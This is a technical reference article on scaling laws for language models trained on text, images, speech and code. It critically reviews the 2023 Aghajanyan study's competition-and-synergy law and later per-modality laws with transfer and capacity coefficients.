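# Scaling laws for mixed-modal language models: competition and synergy between text, images, speech and code

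## Training one model on text, images, speech and code

A mixed-modal language model is a single neural network that learns from several kinds of data, such as text, images, speech and computer code, all converted into sequences of discrete symbols. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a network will perform from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Researchers find the formula by training many small and medium-sized networks and fitting a curve to the results. Most early scaling laws covered only text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory, extended them to models that learn from two kinds of data at once.

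A developer who wants software that handles both speech and text can train two models or one. In a single model, the two kinds of data share weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. They may compete for the model's limited capacity, or what the network learns from one may improve its predictions on the other. Earlier work on multilingual models had found both effects between languages, and had also found that a larger model reduced the interference. Aghajanyan and colleagues cite that work as a parallel, and they treat it as an open question how far scale alone can overcome competition between kinds of data.

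### Turning pictures and sound into tokens

A language model predicts the next token in a sequence. Each token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For text, the usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours until the vocabulary is full, so a typical token is a piece of a word.

A colour image 256 pixels on a side consists of 196,608 numbers, and the computation needed to run a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, rises steeply with the length of the sequence. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore first compressed each image with a separate network called an image tokeniser. Its encoder shrinks the image eightfold in each direction, to a 32 by 32 grid, and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. The tokeniser then finds the nearest entry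 to each vector in a learned codebook of 8,192 entries and uses that entry's number as the token. Each image becomes 1,024 tokens, which a decoder can turn back into an image.

Compressing pictures into tokens loses some information. A standard classifier recognised 81.56% of the original test pictures and 79.83% of the same pictures after the tokeniser had encoded and decoded them. With a coarser tokeniser, which used 256 tokens per picture and a codebook of 1,024 entries, the figure dropped to 69.25%. A finer tokeniser keeps more of the picture but produces a longer sequence.

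For speech, the team used HuBERT, a network that learns by predicting hidden stretches of a recording. A clustering step sorts HuBERT's internal features into 2,000 groups, and the group number is the token, at 50 tokens per second of audio. The amount of information lost depends on the recordings. Converting speech to tokens and back raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from 2.04 to 2.34 on one test set, but from 3.55 to 9.06 on another, LibriSpeech. The LibriSpeech result is hard to reconcile with the team's description of "very little information loss".

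Image codes, speech codes and pieces of text shared one vocabulary of 65,536 (2^16) tokens, so a single network could train on any mixture of them with one measure of error. Discrete image tokens are one of several designs. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, 2025) examines models that take in raw inputs without a dedicated image encoder.

### Loss and perplexity

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average of these values over many positions. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

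Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a test sequence probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69 and 2.08 nats, which average 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, here e^1.39 = 4, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. A model that gives equal probability to each of 65,536 tokens has a loss of 11.1 nats and a perplexity of 65,536.

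Both measures are averages per token, and a token may represent a patch of an image, a fiftieth of a second of sound or half a word. A different tokeniser would change the perplexities, so a perplexity of 50 on images and 18 on text does not show that images are harder to model.

### The unimodal law

The starting point for the 2023 study was a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. For a model with N parameters (weights) trained on D tokens, it predicts

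L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the next word can't always be predicted. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite network, which falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The exponents α and β set how fast the two penalties shrink as the network and the data grow, while A and B set their starting size. All five constants come from fitting.

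Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 text models to fit this law, which they used to decide how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger network and more data. They concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, and tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes this conclusion as reproduced and robust to sizable perturbations. However, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and found that the curve with the published constants did not fit them adequately. The shape of the law therefore deserves more trust than any particular set of constants. Other groups have since fitted the same shape to different material, including data on single biological cells in *Scaling an Autoregressive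 Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026), where the fitted curve was within about 2% of the measured losses.

Aghajanyan and colleagues chose this form partly because it is a sum, which makes it easy to add terms for the interaction between two modalities.

### Design of the 2023 study

The study treats a "modality" as something to be tested for. Take a model of one data set and measure its perplexity on a second. If that is more than three times its perplexity on the first, the two count as distinct modalities. (That is the rule in the prose. The printed equation squares the threshold, which would make it nine.) By this test code is a different modality from English text, although both consist of typed characters. The team settled on seven:

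- text, from a mostly English corpus of 180 billion tokens
- images without captions, 614 billion tokens
- the same images with their captions, 690 billion tokens
- speech, from podcasts, audiobooks, parliamentary debates and similar recordings
- speech with aligned transcripts
- code
- molecules, written as strings of chemical symbols

Two of the seven modalities already combine different kinds of token. Judging by the sizes of the two image data sets, about 89% of the tokens in the captioned images are image tokens, so the "image-text" data is much closer to images than to text.

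For each modality, the team trained networks of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens, which gave 21 combinations of size and data for fitting five constants. They then trained on seven pairs of modalities, with half the tokens from each modality. In total, they did more than 250 runs over two months on a cluster of 768 graphics processors, including a speech and text test at 30 billion parameters, well outside the range of the fits.

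To keep the runs comparable, the team trained each model on every document only once and automatically restarted a run with a lower learning rate if its perplexity failed to fall over 500 million tokens. The training objective was slightly unusual because the models also had to fill in missing stretches using the context on both sides, so the team repeated the speech and text fits with ordinary next-token prediction. The constants barely changed, with α falling from 0.18 to 0.17 for text and from 0.31 to 0.30 for speech.

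### The fitted constants, and what they measure

The table below lists the five constants that Aghajanyan and colleagues published for each modality. The last column, calculated from α, gives the factor by which the network must grow to halve the penalty for finite size.

| Modality | A | B | E | α | β | Growth in N that halves A/N^α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 611.91 | 4484.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 6.5 times |
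| Molecules | 158.19 | 189.36 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 6.5 times |
| Speech-text | 180.68 | 234.13 | 2.69 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 9 times |
| Speech | 154.45 | 205.10 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 9 times |
| Text | 492.51 | 1987.40 | 2.42 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 47 times |
| Image | 340.96 | 875.30 | 2.84 | 0.13 | 0.13 | about 210 times |
| Image-text | 320.51 | 658.31 | 2.47 | 0.12 | 0.11 | about 320 times |

Code improves quickly with scale and images slowly, with text in between. Making the network ten times larger cuts the size penalty by a factor of 2.3 for code, 1.5 for text and 1.35 for images. More data has a similar effect, with a data exponent β of 0.32 for code, 0.22 for text and 0.13 for images. Two modalities that share a network may therefore need very different increases in model size and data, even before accounting for any interaction between them.

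There is a difficulty with the unit, however. The study calls L a loss, and a loss should be in nats. The following check is this reference's own arithmetic. For the largest text run in the fits, with 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the published constants give

2.42 + 8.39 + 7.56 ≈ 18.4

and for image-text

2.47 + 21.22 + 40.59 ≈ 64.

If these numbers were losses, the largest networks would predict far worse after 100 billion tokens of training than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, which has a loss of only 11.1 nats. They would be unremarkable as perplexities, corresponding to losses of about 2.9 and 4.2 nats.

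The printed fitting procedure also suggests that the formula predicts perplexity rather than loss. Hoffmann and colleagues compare the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed loss, a practice that *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls standard for power laws. The 2023 formula keeps the logarithm of the prediction but subtracts L from it instead of log L. If L is the observed loss in nats, the fit matches the logarithm of E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the loss, so the sum itself must equal e^L, which is the perplexity. A "log" dropped in typesetting could explain the formula but not the constants. The study's graphs also plot perplexity, and the image results lie between 10 and 100, which is the range the constants give.

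The value of E for code, 0.16, is inconsistent with this reading because perplexity cannot be below 1. This doesn't matter within the range of the experiments, since the code constants give a perplexity of about 1.7 for the largest run. But at 6.7 billion parameters, the predicted perplexity drops below 1 at roughly 800 billion tokens, eight times the largest data set in the fits, so the code curve must fail before that point.

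The published constants are thus better read as constants for perplexity than for loss. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their text constants similar to Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla's are for loss, which is in different units, so the resemblance means little. The ranking of code above text and text above images does not depend on that comparison.

### Gato and the case for one general model

Much of the wider interest in these formulas came from Gato, a model DeepMind presented in 2022. Gato was a single transformer with 1.18 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and controlled a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitation, and for the control tasks it imitated specialised networks that had each been trained on one task. Many readers were impressed that one network could do all this, but this did not show whether the tasks helped each other.

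Transfer is an improvement on one task that comes from training on another. Oliver Sourbut's essay *Gato's generalisation*, written deliberately as devil's advocacy, reviews DeepMind's published results for Gato and finds little transfer. When DeepMind trained Gato further on a new task, Gato learned quickly if its earlier training had included closely related tasks and slowly if it had not. Any earlier training made Gato worse at a boxing game, the only Atari game held back for testing. The evidence is thin, since DeepMind held back only four tasks in total. Sourbut concluded that Gato was no more general than the collection of specialists it had learned from.

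Others thought this was the wrong test for a small first version. In the comments on *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer for non-technical readers, one commenter pointed out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 had also trailed specialised systems, and argued that what mattered was whether the approach would scale. The 2023 study, published during this debate, offered a formula for predicting that. Forum readers took the formula to predict that large enough models would show the transfer between modalities that people had looked for in Gato and not found.

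In the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate that language models will use up the stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. They consider training on other kinds of data as one way around the shortage, and cite the 2023 study as evidence that several modalities have "some synergy with text". They suggest that similar experiments could identify which data sets would effectively enlarge the stock of text. However, they estimate that there are not enough existing images and video to prevent the shortage.

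The forum discussion is based on a larger claim that scale alone will make one general model better than several specialised ones. Deriving that claim from the 2023 study requires four premises.

1. Past some size, a model trained jointly on two modalities beats separate models trained on the same number of tokens per modality. This is what the two-modality law predicts, and what the 30-billion-parameter run was meant to test.
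2. Developers can afford that size, along with the data to go with it. A crossing point that exists only on paper would not change what anyone builds.
3. The benefit extends beyond pairs. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that their formula, being a sum, can take in any number of modalities, but the pairs are all they fitted. A general model would have to accommodate many kinds of data at once.
4. Lower loss brings broader ability. The formulas predict average error on the next token. People who hoped for more from Gato wanted a system that would pick up an unfamiliar game or put something it had read to use in moving a robot arm.

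Sceptics of general agents had most to say about the fourth premise. One participant in the forum discussion accepted that synergy was possible and would probably grow with scale, but expected separate networks that use one another as tools to be far more economically useful. In this participant's view, a general model is worthwhile when it becomes correspondingly better at some new task that none of the specialised systems could do.

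## The 2023 law and its prediction of when competition ends

If two kinds of data had nothing to do with each other and never got in each other's way, one model trained on both would do as well, on average, as two separate models. Aghajanyan and colleagues took this as their baseline and added terms for what changes when the two share a network. Their two-modality law is

L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] / 2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D_i + D_j)^β

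Here D_i and D_j are the numbers of tokens from each modality, and the bracket contains the two unimodal laws. The other constants reuse the letters A, B, α and β, but the team fitted new values for each pair of modalities.

C is the synergy constant. If two data sets share information, learning one should make the other easier to predict, and C is the maximum amount by which this can lower the loss. It does not depend on model size or the amount of data.

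The last two terms measure competition between the modalities. A/N^α is the loss added by fitting both into a finite network, and B/(D_i + D_j)^β is the loss added by optimising for both during a finite amount of training. Both terms shrink with scale. In a made-up example, two separate models have an average loss of 12, and C = 1.5. If the competition terms are 1.2 and 0.8, the joint model's loss is 12 − 1.5 + 2.0 = 12.5, which is worse than training separately. On a larger network with more data, the terms might fall to 0.6 and 0.5, and the joint model's loss would then be 0.4 lower than the average of two separate models of that size.

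The argument for C comes from information theory and applies to losses in nats, from which shared information can be subtracted. If the pair constants describe perplexity, as the unimodal ones appear to, C is measured in perplexity points and is not a direct measure of shared information.

The law also covers only equal mixtures. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) shows that its more detailed formula reduces to roughly the same structure, an average plus interaction terms, when two modalities contribute equal numbers of tokens. The paper leaves out the constant C.

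Aghajanyan and colleagues chose their seven pairs for variety:

- captioned images and code
- captioned images and transcribed speech
- captioned images and text
- speech and text
- code and text
- molecules and code
- speech and code

The researchers expected code and text to work well together and were less hopeful about captioned images and code. The speech recordings paired with text had no transcripts, so any benefit had to come from general similarities between speech and writing.

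### The competition barrier

Joint training beats separate training when C is larger than the two competition terms combined. The competition barrier is the set of model sizes and data sizes at which the two sides are equal:

C = A/N^α + B/D^β, where D = D_i + D_j

The barrier is a curve on a graph of model size against data. A smaller model can reach it with more data, but a model with fewer than (A/C)^(1/α) parameters never does, even with unlimited data, because the first competition term remains. There is a matching minimum for data.

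Any pair with a positive C must eventually cross the barrier from competition to synergy, because C stays fixed while the competition terms fall towards zero. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, attribute this barrier to the choice of a constant C. The fitting procedure for the unimodal laws also forces A and B to be positive, and the 2023 team says it used the same procedure for the pairs. A law fitted that way can describe competition that turns into synergy as models grow, but not the reverse, so the experiments could determine only where each crossing lies.

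To find the cheapest crossing, the team minimised 6ND along the barrier. This is a standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training, at about six per parameter per token. The paper gives only the result for speech and text, but the general solution is short. Adding 1% to N costs as much as adding 1% to D. The first reduces the capacity term by about α% of its value, and the second reduces the data term by about β% of its value. At the cheapest point the two reductions must be equal, or it would pay to shift spending from one to the other:

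α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Together with the equation for the barrier, this gives

N = [A(α + β)/(βC)]^(1/α) and D = [B(α + β)/(αC)]^(1/β)

The predicted crossing is very sensitive to C because of the exponents 1/α and 1/β. Judging by the axes of the study's graphs, α is roughly 0.15 to 0.35 for the various pairs and β is roughly 0.10 to 0.20. With α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, lowering C by 10% raises the required model size by about 50% and doubles the required data, so reaching the crossing takes about three times as much compute. C is also hard to measure because it is the benefit that would remain without any competition, and every run in the fits still had some competition.

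Readers cannot check how precise the fits are, because neither the paper nor its appendix lists C, A, B, α or β for any pair. The α and β values appear only as unlabelled points in scatter plots, and the barriers appear only as curves on graphs for four of the seven pairs.

### The predicted crossing for speech and text

For speech and text, Aghajanyan and colleagues predicted that the crossing requiring the least compute would come at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Training at that size takes 6 × 28.35 billion × 45.12 billion, or about 7.7 × 10^21, operations, a little under twice the compute of the largest run in the fits. For this pair, at least, the crossing was well within a large laboratory's budget in 2023.

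Joint training also needs no extra compute at that point. Two separate models with N parameters each, trained on half the tokens each, need the same number of operations as one joint model with N parameters trained on all of them. The separate models have 2N parameters in total, so a joint model that only matches their performance halves the number of parameters a developer has to store.

However, crossing the barrier with the least compute is a poor way to train a good model, because it uses about 1.6 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used about 20. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute would train a model of about 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. Whether that model would also cross the barrier depends on the unpublished constants.

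### The test at 30 billion parameters

The team tested the prediction using the nearest standard architecture, which has 30 billion parameters, and 50 billion tokens, slightly more than predicted to allow for error. At this size, and at 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, they trained one model on speech, one on text and one on both. They report that the prediction held and that the largest joint model crossed the competition barrier.

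The 30-billion-parameter test extrapolated in model size, to about 4.5 times the largest model in the fits, but its 50 billion training tokens were within the range of data the fits covered. The test locates the barrier only loosely. If the modalities still competed in the 2.7-billion-parameter model but not in the 30-billion-parameter one, the crossing at 50 billion tokens could be anywhere in that elevenfold range of sizes. The other six pairs were not tested at 30 billion parameters, so their crossings remain extrapolations.

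The size of the gain is also unclear. According to the abstract, the joint model "significantly outperforms" the separate ones, but the paper gives no figure for the margin. The law predicts a very small gain. The test exceeded the predicted crossing point by 6% in model size and 11% in data. With exponents in the range shown in the graphs, the competition terms would have been only 1 to 2% smaller than C, and that difference is the net benefit. A large gain would mean that the law had overestimated the scale at which competition ends.

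The main evidence is a graph comparing the joint model with the separate ones during training, but its caption is inconsistent. According to the caption, the plotted ratio is the average perplexity of the separate models divided by the perplexity of the joint model, and a ratio below 1 means the model has broken through the barrier. Lower perplexity is better, so with that definition a ratio below 1 would mean that the joint model was worse.

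One of the two statements must be inverted, probably the definition. The graph's vertical axis runs from 0.9 to 1.7. If the graph shows joint perplexity divided by the separate average, the smaller models would be above 1, which indicates competition, and the largest would finish slightly below 1. This reading matches both the team's account and the law's prediction of a narrow crossing. It would also limit the gain to about 10%.

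It is also unclear whether the models were compared after seeing equal amounts of each modality. The team compared them "per timestep", and the paper does not mention adjusting for the amount of data seen. Without an adjustment, a model trained only on speech has seen twice as much speech at a given step as a model that divides its tokens between speech and text. By the published unimodal constants, the extra data would lower the separate models' average perplexity by about 7%, so the joint model would have beaten a lower perplexity than the definition of synergy requires.

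### The averaging problem

The paper does not explain how the team computed one perplexity for a mixture of speech and text, and the result could depend on the method. Two natural methods are to average the separate perplexities for speech and text, or to pool the tokens, average their losses and convert that average into a perplexity.

The two methods give different results even when the modalities do not interact. Suppose separate models for two modalities have perplexities of 12 and 4, and a joint model matches them on both. Averaging gives 8. Pooling averages the logarithms, which gives √(12 × 4) ≈ 6.9. Comparing the joint model's pooled 6.9 with the separate models' average of 8 would therefore show a 13% improvement that does not exist. The pooled figure is always lower unless the two perplexities are equal, and the gap grows as the difference between them grows.

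For speech and text, the average and pooled perplexities are far apart. The estimates here are this reference's own, calculated from the published unimodal constants. With 30 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens of each kind, separate models would have a perplexity of about 19.1 on text and 3.8 on speech. The average is 11.4 and the pooled value is 8.5. Pooling alone would make the joint model look about 26% better, which is more than the largest gain the graph allows, about 10%. If the team pooled the joint model's tokens but averaged the separate models' perplexities, a ratio between 0.9 and 1 would indicate competition, and the reported crossing would be an artefact.

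There is evidence for both methods. Metaseq, the code base used to train the 2023 models, began as a copy of fairseq, where pooling is the default. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.criterions.cross_entropy* adds up the losses from all tokens, divides by the number of tokens and derives perplexity from the result. But the team could also separate the modalities, since it published a perplexity curve for speech tokens alone.

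Another graph in the study suggests that the team used averaging. It shows the fitted law for captioned images and code, with a colour scale marked from 40 to 95. These two modalities have very different perplexities, so averaging and pooling should give very different results. With no interaction between the modalities, the unimodal constants imply averages between about 35 and 59 across the range of the experiments, and pooled values between about 12 and 26, well below the bottom of the scale. Averaging plus some competition would explain the scale, while pooling would require competition severe enough to multiply the perplexity. If the team used the same method for the 30-billion-parameter test, the crossing was probably real.

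Averaging has its own drawback, because the modality with the higher perplexity dominates the average. With perplexities of 19.1 for text and 3.8 for speech, a 5% improvement on text would cancel a 25% deterioration on speech. A joint model could therefore cross the barrier while getting much worse at one of the two modalities.

### Four patterns during training

The speech-only perplexity curve for a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text is plotted on an axis from 5 to 6. For a speech-only model of that size trained on the same amount of speech, the unimodal constants predict a perplexity of about 3.8. Sharing a network with text therefore seems to have made speech perplexity considerably worse at this size, which an average can conceal.

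The same curve illustrates the first of four patterns that Aghajanyan and colleagues describe. Average perplexity over both modalities fell smoothly, but speech perplexity stalled for about 15,000 steps (15 billion tokens) before improving again. The network seemed to improve on one modality at a time, which the team compares to coordinate ascent, a method that adjusts one variable at a time while holding the others fixed.

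Small classifiers that Ma and Narayanan trained to read digits from pictures and recordings show a loose parallel. The networks quickly learned the answers that either source alone could supply, but their error on answers that required both stayed at chance level for a while before it fell. The delay in these networks affected one kind of information, whereas in the 2023 models it affected a whole modality.

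Second, stalls take up less of the training as models grow. The team measured the share of training after warm-up in which the loss on a modality did not fall. For image tokens, this share ranged from roughly a quarter to three-fifths, depending on the modality pair and model size. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, it correlated with α, the exponent of the capacity term, but not with β. The team attributes the smaller share in larger models to their having room to improve on all modalities at once. This fits the law's account of competition for capacity, but the correlation with α does not establish the cause.

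The third pattern concerns batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update of its weights. The main runs used batches of 1 million tokens. In a side experiment, the team tried batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8 million, plus half a million where text was involved, training on 5 billion tokens each time. They compared the best batch size for a pair of modalities with the sum of the best sizes for each modality alone, and found that the ratio correlated with β. They offer this as a guide for choosing settings when the best ones for each modality are already known. Its practical value is limited, because a developer must first train a series of joint models to learn β.

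The experiment may also have been too short for the larger batches. With 8 million tokens per batch, 5 billion tokens allow only 625 updates. The team's standard schedule raises the learning rate from zero over the first 500 updates, and the paper states that these runs followed the standard regime. The learning rate would then have still been rising for four-fifths of training in the 8-million-token runs.

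Khandelwal and colleagues later found that the best batch size varied much less between modalities. They trained their smallest and largest models on 30 billion tokens with batches of about 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, and the largest batch was best or nearly best for text, images and audio. Their models were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights, so the results are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Still, the results cast doubt on whether the 2023 pattern is a general rule.

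The fourth pattern is that some models train less stably than others. The gradient, which is the correction computed for the weights at each update, sometimes jumps suddenly in size, and many such spikes are a sign of instability. The team found that the number of spikes rose with log(N)/α, so large models of pairs with a low α had the most. A low α means that competition for capacity fades slowly as the network grows, which the team interprets as a sign of strong competition. Larger models thus seem to have shorter stalls but less stable training.

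Most of the variation in log(N)/α comes from α. Between 8 million and 6.7 billion parameters, log(N) rises by a factor of only 1.4, while α differs between pairs by a factor of about 2.3. There are only seven pairs, and so only seven values of α, though the graph may contain dozens of training runs. The evidence on batch size has the same weakness, since β also has one value per pair. With so few pairs, any other property that varies with the exponents, such as whether a pair includes images, could produce the same correlations.

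## Measuring which modality helps and which one pays

### What the synergy constant could stand for

The 2023 law predicts a shift from competition to synergy only because it contains the constant C. Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute C to mutual information, the information that two data sets share.

This explanation holds for paired data, such as images with their captions. For a perfect predictor, the loss on a pair is

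H(image) + H(caption) − I(image; caption)

where H is the unavoidable loss on each part alone and I is the mutual information. A caption that mentions a red bus makes the picture easier to predict. Even a perfect model would benefit, because the caption carries facts about that particular picture. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimated the saving by comparing a model's loss on captioned images with its loss when the caption was blank. In the other direction, from image to caption, the saving was about 8 nats, which made a picture 32 pixels on a side worth only two or three words. The estimates varied with model size, so even for paired data the saving was not constant over the sizes tested.

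Khandelwal and colleagues point out that with unpaired data, a second modality could not lower the best possible loss, because a model with unlimited capacity and unlimited data from one modality would already predict that modality as well as anything can. A second modality might still help a smaller model reach that loss sooner. In their view, a constant gain belongs only in a law for the joint likelihood of paired data, the probability a model gives to both halves of a pair together.

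The objection applies directly to the 30-billion-parameter test, whose speech and text were unpaired. It also applies to the other six modality pairs, because the 2023 team built every mixture from two separate data sets. Captioned images match images with text, but the unimodal law for captioned images already includes the benefit of that matching.

C could still reasonably approximate a benefit that fades slowly. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, prove that such a benefit exists in a simplified setting, where each image or text is a weighted sum of hidden factors plus random noise and some factors affect both. Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, adds up across independent samples. Text therefore reduces uncertainty about the shared factors even if no text describes any of the images. One text can even help more than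 one extra image if it reveals a factor that the images collected so far leave undetermined. With enough images, however, that uncertainty would disappear without any text, and adding text would no longer help.

The 2023 data exponents for speech and text suggest that this help might fade slowly. With those exponents, the penalty for limited data falls by about half between 5 billion and 100 billion tokens, the range of the fits, and help that shrank at the same rate would also halve. A constant would approximate that decline only crudely. It might still locate a crossing near the fitted sizes, where the speech and text crossing lay, but it would mislead at larger sizes. Aghajanyan and colleagues expected more scaling to increase the synergy, whereas fading help would produce a gain that peaks and then shrinks towards zero.

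### A separate loss for each modality

An average over two modalities cannot show which one benefits. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore wrote a separate law for each of text, vision and audio. For a modality m it has the familiar shape

L_m = E_m + A_m/(N_eff)^α_m + B_m/(D_eff)^β_m

but with effective numbers of parameters and tokens in place of the actual ones. The effective number of parameters is

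N_eff = N × exp[c_m(1 − h_m)]

where h_m is the modality's share of the training tokens, so 1 − h_m is the share that goes to everything else. If c_m is negative, other data uses up capacity that modality m would otherwise have. If it is positive, other data makes the network more useful for m.

The effective number of tokens is the number of distinct tokens from modality m, multiplied by two factors. One accounts for repetition, since a second pass over the same data teaches less than new data. The other accounts for transfer:

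exp(sum of v_k→m × h_k over the other modalities k)

Each coefficient v_k→m has a direction, so the law can represent a case where text helps vision but vision harms text. The exponentials keep the effective numbers above zero even when interference is severe.

The team fitted the law to 268 runs at six model sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, on up to 150 billion tokens. All the models were mixtures of experts, in which each token passed through one shared expert and two chosen from 16 others. The runs covered single modalities, pairs, and mixtures of all three. The vision data was images with captions before or after them, and about half the audio data came with text, so the vision and audio losses include some text tokens.

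### Who helps whom

The fitted transfer coefficients show mostly harm:

| Data added | Effect on text | Effect on vision | Effect on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.583 | −0.102 |
| Vision | −0.558 | – | −0.795 |
| Audio | +0.146 | +0.130 | – |

These values imply that in an equal mixture of text and vision, a text token is worth about 0.76 of a token in text-only training, and a vision token about 0.75 of one in vision-only training. Audio loses the most value when mixed with vision, and an audio token in an equal mixture is worth about 0.67 of one in audio-only training.

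The two positive coefficients for audio are indistinguishable from zero. When the team refitted the law to random 90% subsets of the data, audio's effect on text averaged +0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.292, and its effect on vision averaged −0.014 with a standard deviation of 0.206. The size of text's mild harm to audio is also uncertain, since it averaged −0.240 in the same refits, more than twice the value in the table. The estimates of the harm text and vision do to each other, and of the harm vision does to audio, were much more stable.

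Even a separate loss for vision mixes two tasks: image understanding, in which the model predicts a caption from an image, and image generation, in which it predicts an image from a caption. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the two separately, text helped understanding (+0.400) and hurt generation (−0.716). Audio also helped understanding (+0.346) but made little difference to generation (+0.052). The contrast for text is plausible because the model predicts text tokens in the understanding task, but the paper gives no margin of error for these separate fits.

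Competition for parameters was more uniform, with data from other modalities reducing the effective size of the network for all three. The capacity coefficients are −0.46 for text, −0.85 for vision and −1.87 for audio. For a modality that supplies 10% of the training tokens, the effective parameter count is therefore exp(−0.46 × 0.9) = 0.66 of the total for text, 0.47 for vision and 0.19 for audio. On audio, an 8.3-billion-parameter model would perform like one with about 1.5 billion parameters trained on audio alone, before counting any interference through the data.

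The effect on the loss is smaller than these fractions suggest, because the capacity penalty falls slowly as a network grows. At a 10% share, the penalty rises by about 15% for text, 50% for vision and 70% for audio.

Khandelwal and colleagues checked which experts handled which tokens in a mixture of experts and found almost no separation by modality. In the largest model, text and vision tokens used the experts in nearly identical proportions. Reserving some experts for each modality might have avoided this competition. The team suggests that a training penalty meant to make the model use all the experts equally may be partly responsible for the lack of separation.

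### Repeated data

Audio and image collections are often smaller than text collections, so developers may train on them several times. The law values r passes over a data set at

1 + R[1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R)]

passes over new data. R is the most that repetition can ever add, and the fits put it at 1.00 for vision and 1.76 for audio. A second pass over vision data is worth 63% of a pass over new data, a third 23% and a fifth only 3%. For audio, the third pass is worth 43% and the fifth 14%. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that repeating either kind of data more than twice is rarely worth the compute.

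Their worked example departs from this advice. They used the law to choose a mixture for a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, giving the three modalities equal importance. The calculated optimum makes 2.6 passes over the vision data and 5.3 over the audio data but leaves about a third of the available text unused. This is probably because repeated tokens count towards a modality's share of the mixture. Extra passes over audio therefore increase its effective parameters and reduce interference from vision, even when the model learns little about audio from them. None of the runs tested such a mixture near that size.

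### How far to trust the coefficients

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three runs left out of the fit. One trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model from scratch on 200 billion tokens, mostly text. The other two started from an 8.3-billion-parameter model already trained on text and continued training it on different mixtures.

| Held-out run | Text error | Vision error | Audio error |
|---|---|---|---|
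| From scratch, 92.5% text | +2.51% | −0.09% | −2.13% |
| Continued, 20% text | −6.73% | +0.11% | −0.10% |
| Continued, 80% text | −1.04% | +1.70% | −0.10% |

Eight of the nine predictions are within 2.6% of the measured loss. Five are within 1.1%, although the paper's text reports six. In the worst case, the text loss rose sharply when the model switched to mostly images and audio, and it had not settled by the end of the run. The law predicted 2.60 nats, but the model reached only 2.78. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.999 between predicted and measured losses, but this is weak evidence because the three modalities have very different losses, and even a law that captured only those differences would produce a high correlation.

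Predicting the total loss accurately does not show that every coefficient in the law is correct. When the team refitted the law without its capacity terms, its typical error rose by 38%, and without its repetition terms, by 49%. Removing all six transfer coefficients left the typical error essentially unchanged, although the worst error rose from 2.16% to 2.61%. The team also fitted the law with and without transfer to smaller models and used each version to predict the loss of the largest. The version without transfer did worse when fitted to only the two or three smallest sizes, but slightly better when fitted to four or five.

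The evidence that modalities compete for capacity is therefore stronger than the evidence for each direction of transfer. As the team acknowledges, the coefficients also depend on the tokenisers, the data and the architecture, so they should not be applied to the dense models of 2023, in which every token uses all the weights.

### When scale can turn harm into gain

The law gives a simple condition for a crossing. Compare a joint model with a model of the same size trained only on modality m, using the same m tokens. The change in loss from joint training is

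(A/N^α)(e^a − 1) + (B/D^β)(e^b − 1)

where a = −αc(1 − h), and b is −β times the weighted sum of the transfer coefficients. Here D counts only tokens from modality m, and the mixture stays fixed.

If the capacity coefficient and the total transfer are both negative, a and b are positive, so both parts of the sum add to the loss. Growing the model shrinks the first part and adding data shrinks the second, so the harm approaches zero but never becomes a gain. This happens for text mixed with vision, and for vision mixed with text when understanding and generation share one loss.

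If both coefficients are positive, joint training helps at every size, though the benefit fades. Joint training can switch between hurting and helping only if the coefficients have opposite signs. All three fitted capacity coefficients are negative, so a switch would require positive transfer with a benefit large enough to outweigh the loss of capacity.

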